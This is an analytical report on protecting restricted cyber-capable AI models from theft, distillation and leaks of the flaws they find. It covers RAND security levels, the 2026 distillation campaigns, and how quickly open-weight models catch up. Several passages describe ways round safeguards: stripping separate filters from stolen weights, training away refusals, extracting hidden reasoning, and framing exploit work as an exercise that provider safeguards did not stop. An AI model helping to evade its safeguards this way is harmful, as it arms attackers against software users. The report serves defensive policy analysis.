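Researchers who leave also take their know-how with them, and this is legal. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communist ties. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. An AI developer that dismisses a loyal researcher because of their nationality may likewise give a rival state the knowledge it was trying to protect.

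Someone's nationality can therefore justify closer questions about possible pressure, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to trust. Limiting each person's access to what their job requires, and checking how they use it, also works against citizens who sell secrets. Google could have examined Ding's uploads in 2022 without knowing his nationality.

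## Could an adversary copy the model itself?

An adversary could get the original model by stealing its weights, or make an imitation through distillation, which means training another model on the restricted model's answers. No developer appears to have publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights from its own servers. Several have reported distillation on a huge scale, though of models on general sale.

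### What a thief would have

Theft leaves the original files in place, so a developer that doesn't notice the transfer may never learn that a copy exists. The developer's controls on customers wouldn't apply to the thief, whose requests would never reach the developer's computers. The filters that screen questions about hacking are usually separate programs on those computers, so they wouldn't come with the weights. The thief could also train away the model's own refusals.

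A state that stole a model might lose control of its copy, which could then reach criminals. The National Security Agency lost control of its EternalBlue exploit, and within weeks of the exploit's publication in 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world.

The number of computers a thief would need to run a stolen model depends on the model's size. Developers rarely publish this for closed models, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, all of which should fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a thief would need at least 20 of them for a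 model this size, or three standard servers with eight chips each. If a chip rented for $3 an hour (an assumed price), the three servers would cost about $630,000 a year.

A major criminal group could afford that, and a state could afford it easily. Running thousands of copies at once, for instance to search the world's software for flaws, would take far more chips, which US export controls make harder for China to get.

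### Five levels of security

In 2024, experts helped RAND grade attackers and work out what would stop them. The study sorts 38 methods of stealing model weights into nine categories, from stolen credentials to armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, and strong protection against one category does little against the others. Eight of the methods are probably beyond anyone below OC4, the level of many intelligence agencies, so a developer can keep criminals out and still be vulnerable to a state.

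The study therefore defines five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers of the corresponding grade.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof at login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive access, outside security tests |
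| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, encryption of weights during use where possible |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection that probably requires help from national security agencies |

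The jump from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal for restricted models because SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Defences against insiders also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer, because the two look much alike to the company's systems.

The size of the weights helps the defender. A 750-word answer takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 2.8 terabytes of weights holds as much data as 700 million such answers. A one-gigabit connection could carry the weights out in just over six hours. If hardware limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 26 days, giving the security team time to notice.

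Such a limit only helps if it covers every place that holds the weights. A developer may keep copies for research, for its own staff and for customers, and may also run the model on another company's computers. Amazon's government cloud, for example, serves Mythos 5.2 to US public agencies, so the security of that model's weights probably depends on Amazon as well as Anthropic.

### Which thieves developers don't claim to stop

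When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The company described more than 100 measures, including two-person approval for sensitive access and limits on outgoing data. It aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, which is roughly what SL3 requires. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and a restricted security model gives a state a good reason to target its developer.

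Google DeepMind used the RAND scale in its safety framework of February 2025. It recommended SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels reflected how much security it thought each danger required, not what it had achieved. By RAND's definition, SL2 would not reliably stop a major criminal group.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help. Developers may well have improved their defences since making these statements, particularly after they began restricting models, but a company's claim that it can stop most attackers does not cover a determined state.

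Companies choose when to disclose a break-in, so the lack of any announced theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public didn't find out until The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. According to the Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

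### How LLaMA became public

Weights can also leak through people the developer has approved. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. Meta restricted the weights to approved researchers at universities, companies, governments and nonprofits, and decided each application case by case.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but by then many people had them, and within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Each approved researcher had received the complete files, so one person could defeat the vetting of everyone else by sharing them, without anyone having to break into Meta.

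RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The possible second case involved Mistral, a French developer, which confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. That customer, too, had legitimate access.

Members of Glasswing and Daybreak don't hold the weights, so the LLaMA precedent applies to those who do, such as a cloud company or an evaluator with white-box access. It also shows how little a developer can do after a leak, since LLaMA would have stayed public even if Meta had traced the leak and expelled the culprit.

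### How a student model learns from a teacher

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used LLaMA in a well-known demonstration of distillation. They trained its smallest version on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions in much the same way as OpenAI's, and the project cost less than $600.

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's owner collects questions, records the teacher's answers and usually discards the bad ones. During training, the student receives a question and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher produced more likely.

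The usual measure of the student's error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the teacher's token. Suppose the teacher names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the student gives that word a probability of 30%. The error is 1.20. If training raises the probability to 60%, the error falls to 0.51. After millions of small corrections like this, the student tends to answer similar new questions as the teacher would.

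Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who popularised the method in 2015, trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. A teacher that gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8% as Australia's capital also shows which wrong answer is most plausible, so the student learns more from each example. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it produces. Many developers also hide most of the reasoning a model writes before answering, partly because that reasoning is good training material.

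The student's owner can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks. The student then improves by trial and error as well as by imitation, so it isn't strictly limited to the teacher's level of ability.

Even so, the copy is usually partial. A student learns mainly what the questions cover, and no collection of questions covers everything a large model can do. The answers also show only the result of the teacher's computation, so a weak student may learn the teacher's style without gaining its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested students trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data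 didn't cover well.

Those students had at most 13 billion parameters, and later ones did better. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its own model R1 to help prepare 800,000 examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter student on them. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also gave the same starting model extensive trial-and-error training without a teacher, and that version solved only 47%. Learning from a good teacher can evidently improve a model more than extensive trial and error, at least in a subject where a computer can check the answers.

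### The campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distils them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said it believed that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

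| Accused developer | Exchanges | Main abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

The developers allegedly bought access from resellers of the kind that serve ordinary users in China. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Each request looked harmless on its own, and the campaign became visible only when tens of thousands of near-identical requests arrived from coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it used technical details of the requests to trace some to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign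 while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google and Anthropic have made similar accusations. In February, Google described a campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that operators linked to Alibaba had used roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

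An adversary can spread its requests across so many accounts that each sends only a few. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. The operators had found a way to extract the models' hidden reasoning, a method OpenAI has since blocked. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for this. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that leading American companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and must weigh prevention against easy access for everyone else.

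### The official warning and the replies

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

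The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, does not mean that the government directed them. The article also questions the agencies' recommendation that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing, which could be dangerous for a hospital checking its software.

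None of the six accused companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, so the public has no detailed rebuttal from any of them. The Chinese government did respond, through a foreign ministry spokesperson who called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a state newspaper report by Chen and Li (2026), says that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and that it threatened countermeasures.

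The ministry had made a similar argument in July about Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that everybody distils. The claims are compatible, but the second would matter less if the first were plainly true.

Some American companies also object to treating distillation as an attack. Caixin Global reports that in July Nvidia published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urging policymakers not to confuse a standard method with unauthorised copying. The White House makes a similar distinction. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital and condemns only large-scale, covert distillation.

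### Could distillation reach a restricted model?

All the models named in these accusations were on general sale. A restricted model is a harder target, because an adversary can't open thousands of accounts on it. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, an adversary would need about 5,100 accounts to match Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges, which is about as many as a programme of 200 organisations might have in total. It would need about 225 accounts to match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

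The average may understate what one account could supply. An approved company that scans its code every night might legitimately send thousands of requests a day, and an intruder using that account could hide many of their own among them. The developer would have to notice a change in the kind of request, since the volume would look normal.

An adversary might not need millions of answers. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere took an open-weight model that scored 27% on a mathematics competition and trained it on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. Its score rose to 50%. The starting model was already strong, and the examples probably drew out existing ability more than they added knowledge. It is unclear whether a few thousand answers could improve a model's ability to find software flaws as much. If they could, restricting the number of accounts would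 protect a model less well than the large public campaigns suggest.

The public version of a restricted model is an easier target for an adversary. Fable 5, for example, went on general sale with the same base model as Mythos 5. Its safeguards block most security work, so an adversary distilling it would collect few answers about exploits. The adversary could still collect answers about writing, reading and debugging code, which a model also needs to find flaws, and could then train the student model on published vulnerabilities and leave out the refusals.

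In a June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic argued that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. By their account, the letter did not accuse Alibaba of using Mythos. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched leading American models in two outside tests of security skills. Researchers at Graphistry, which ran one of the tests, suggested, only as a possibility, that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond. If the researchers are right, a developer acquired much of this skill from models that anyone could use.

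### How far distillation narrows the gap

If followers rely heavily on the leaders' answers, a developer can slow them down by withholding a model and its public version. If the followers mostly rely on their own work, withholding the public version would do honest customers a lot of harm and delay the followers only a little.

American officials and Anthropic take the first view. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It also uses this argument to defend export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the answer. In an April 2026 memorandum, however, the White House described distilled models as falling short of the original while appearing comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies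 that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the security skills of Z.ai's earlier GLM 5.1.

The dispute over distillation intensified in July over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. According to Axios, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said at the time that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. Moonshot conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, in a statement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

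Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training K3, because K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 for part of that time. The agencies allege no more than that, since Caixin Global describes the data as material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which refine a model after its main training.

The amount of data also supports this. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 2,000 tokens (an assumed length), they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of Kimi K2's training text. Moonshot must have got most of its models' general knowledge elsewhere, and it needed its own engineers and chips to train them. But a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can change what a model does with its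 knowledge, as happened with DeepSeek's own student model, so both sides could be partly right.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which advocates sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improves a model. A developer could measure this by training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the accused companies can run that comparison, and they have no reason to publish the results.

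## Can attackers use what the model finds without reaching the model?

Before anyone repairs a flaw that a restricted model has found, several organisations may learn of it, including some that have never used the model or been vetted by its developer. An adversary could steal the details from any of them. Once the repair is public, the adversary may be able to work out the flaw from the repair alone.

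### Who knows about a flaw at each stage

| Stage | What happens | Who can learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The model points to a possible flaw | The organisation that ran the search, and the developer if it keeps the records |
| Checking | A person confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is | Any outside security firm that does the checking |
| Report | The finder tells the maintainers, the people who look after the software | The maintainers, and sometimes an outside coordinator |
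| Fix | The maintainers write and test a repair | For open-source software, often anyone who reads the public code |
| Release | The maintainers offer users an updated version | Anyone able to compare the old version with the new one |
| Installation | Users install the update, some of them much later than others | Everyone, once the finder publishes the details |

The fewest people know about a flaw when a company finds it in its own code, because the company also maintains that code. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, usually involves more people. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic has searched more than 1,000 open-source projects separately from its partners' work, and six independent security firms do most of the checking. A state could target one of those firms or a volunteer maintainer's email account instead of Anthropic or a Glasswing partner.

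People who find a flaw usually keep the details private for a fixed time, which has long been 90 days, so that maintainers can fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. The company argues that when one model can find a flaw, others increasingly can too, and says it already sees more cases of rediscovery. Rediscovery makes a stolen list of flaws somewhat less valuable, since attackers would have found some of them anyway, but it also means that keeping the list secret protects defenders for less time.

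### How many flaws remain unrepaired

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2026, but there is no public count of how many they have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures don't include repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own software. Some partners have reported results themselves. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview.

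Anthropic publishes figures for its own search of open-source software. The May total for all severities comes from its dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from KIberblick.

| Date in 2026 | Severity | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High or critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
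| 22 May | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | All | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled between May and November, but the number without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Both numbers are rough. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true backlog may be smaller. Some of the reports are also wrong, because Anthropic sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

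VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". According to KIberblick, the 217 are the flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every repair that maintainers have published, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is the better guide to what an attacker could still use, but even by that count most of the reported flaws remain open.

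The main limit on fixing flaws is the number of people available to check and repair them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws in May that it had not yet reported. Unreported flaws would be especially useful to a thief, because the people who could repair them don't know they exist.

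Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a generally available model. The flaws that stay unfixed longest after a model finds them are therefore probably in software that volunteers maintain, which many companies build into their own products.

### What a stolen list is worth

Attackers have stolen such lists before. In September 2015, Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read roughly 185 private entries in its bug-tracking system. The intruder had logged in as a trusted user, who had apparently used the same password on another website that was breached. The access went back at least a year.

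Fifty-three of the entries described severe flaws, but Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of them when the intruder saw them. The other ten would work against an up-to-date browser, and Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users. Mozilla's fast fixes protected users with up-to-date browsers from the other 43, even though the entries were no longer secret. A thief with a list of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported would find a far smaller share already fixed.

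Suppose an adversary copies a list of 1,000 real flaws, and maintainers fix half of those remaining every 60 days (an invented rate). After six months, 125 would still be unfixed. One of those could be enough for an attack, although many flaws are in software the target doesn't use or are harmless unless combined with others.

So far, there is little sign that attackers have made much use of these findings. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. However, the count includes only published flaws and attacks that someone noticed, so it is weak evidence about whether a careful intelligence service is exploiting flaws from a stolen list.

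An adversary may not need to steal the full record of a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could have exploited it well before the public fix. An analyst who casually mentions a flaw might therefore reveal enough for an adversary with its own capable model to find it.

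### EternalBlue

The best-known leaked finding is EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost. It relied on a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The NSA used the exploit for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, because a fix would have made the exploit useless.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency reportedly then warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. The public still doesn't know who they were or how they got the tools.

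The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after the fix, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers had not needed to find the flaw or develop the exploit themselves. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit, EternalBlue, in NotPetya, an attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. A former White House official put the damage at about $10 billion.

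Glasswing partners look for flaws to fix them, while the NSA kept this one to use in attacks, so a partner's list should become outdated sooner. But WannaCry and NotPetya both spread after Microsoft had released the fix, through computers that didn't have it installed. If the NSA had reported the flaw in the first year, users would have had far longer to update, though some probably still wouldn't have.

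Using a secret exploit can also reveal it to the target. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an NSA attack. A state that steals a list of flaws and exploits them may likewise reveal some of them to its targets.

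### From a public fix to a working attack

A skilled reader can see from a fix which part of the software was wrong. For years, turning that clue into an exploit took scarce expertise, which gave defenders some protection. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model produced eight working exploits.

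An open-weight model can now also turn some public security fixes into working attacks. Mozilla's fixes can appear in Firefox's public code before users receive the update, a delay known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. In the researchers' test environment, opening a web page was enough for the attack to read a file on the visitor's computer.

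Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. They called the task a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay much more than $1,000 for the first success. A major criminal group could still afford that. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. Comparable attempts on Google's Chrome browser also cost around $100,000, but they failed.

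Even with these limits, the experiment shows a gap in what restricted access can protect, because the researchers used neither a restricted model nor a stolen list of flaws. Whenever Glasswing helps fix a flaw in open-source software, the fix may give attackers a similar clue, which they can use against anyone who hasn't yet installed the update. Withholding fixes would be worse, since the flaws would stay open and someone else might find them.

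How much the clue helps attackers depends mostly on how quickly users update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the model needed less than two days. A hospital that tests each update for a month before installing it is exposed for much longer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. However, attackers can already read the changed code. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can also learn from Windows updates, even though Microsoft doesn't publish their source code.

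### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some weaknesses a model finds are harder to fix than a software flaw. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and prove who sent it. If the mathematics behind a widely used method turns out to be weak, everyone who relies on the method may have to replace it, because correcting one program won't fix the weakness.

In July 2026, Anthropic still felt able to publish the cryptographic attacks it had found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used form of encryption. Neither affected any system in use.

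On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

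The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

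Secrecy may not last until everyone else has moved. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She therefore opposes slowing legitimate research, because she thinks this wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

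The companies' experience gives her argument some support, since two of them made discoveries of this kind within months. But they may not have found the same weaknesses, and both have some of the world's strongest models, so a developer with weaker ones might need much longer. The companies may be withholding the dates of their discoveries partly because the dates would help outsiders judge how quickly one laboratory can follow another.

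A rival also learns from the announcement itself that there are weaknesses to find and that it needn't look for them in the post-quantum standards. But the companies could hardly persuade banks and governments to bring forward an expensive replacement without giving a reason.

Replacing the cryptography protects only what people send afterwards. Intelligence services can record encrypted messages today and keep them until they can read them. If any of the weaknesses allow decryption, a state that discovers or steals the method in 2028 could read messages it recorded in 2026, even if every sender had switched to safer cryptography by then.

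## How soon do open-weight models match restricted ones?

An adversary that can't reach a restricted model can wait for an open-weight model that is about as good, which it can use without approval, a stolen login or an insider. In 2026 the wait was roughly half a year. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, became public in November. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, the model attacked simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted since June.

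### How to measure the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers give both kinds of model the same test, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, and subtract its release date from the open-weight model's.

Suppose the best closed models score 40 in January, 50 in April and 65 in July, and an open-weight model scores 50 in September. The first closed model to reach 50 came out in April, so the lag is five months. The open-weight model is also 15 points behind the best closed model, but the lag is more useful for a defender's planning because it is roughly how long the defender had to prepare.

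The method is coarse because scores jump from one model release to the next. If the open-weight model had scored 51, the first closed model to match it would have been the one released in July, and the lag would have shrunk to two months even though the open-weight model was barely different. Researchers often look for a closed model with a similar score instead, which avoids this problem but relies more on their judgement.

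### What AISI found in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

One test used 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest usually require ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

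The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't a leader in hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the lag of 4 to 7 months applies to the best open-weight model, not a typical one.

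The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal group could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition won't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

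### Why Epoch AI's estimates differ

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used it to measure general ability and found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking, measured in October with GLM-5.3.

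Part of the difference is probably due to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's hacking index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Open-weight developers should need longer to match a jump like that than to match an ordinary release.

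Open-weight models can match restricted ones sooner on hacking than on general ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)'s *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rates that model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months.

The method also affects the result. In the scores behind the May estimate, Epoch AI gave the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, 151.6 points in April 2026. That score falls between those of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. The simple matching rule would therefore give a lag of at least five months, not four. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 also included the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Differences of a month or two between studies therefore mean little.

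Lyptus Research rated models by how long the hacking tasks they could complete would take a person. According to The Decoder, it found that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the best models. It also found that the length of task those models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

| Estimate | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
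|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of several | 3 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | Several | 5.7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Average of several | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
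| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, mostly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

### What makes the lag look shorter or longer

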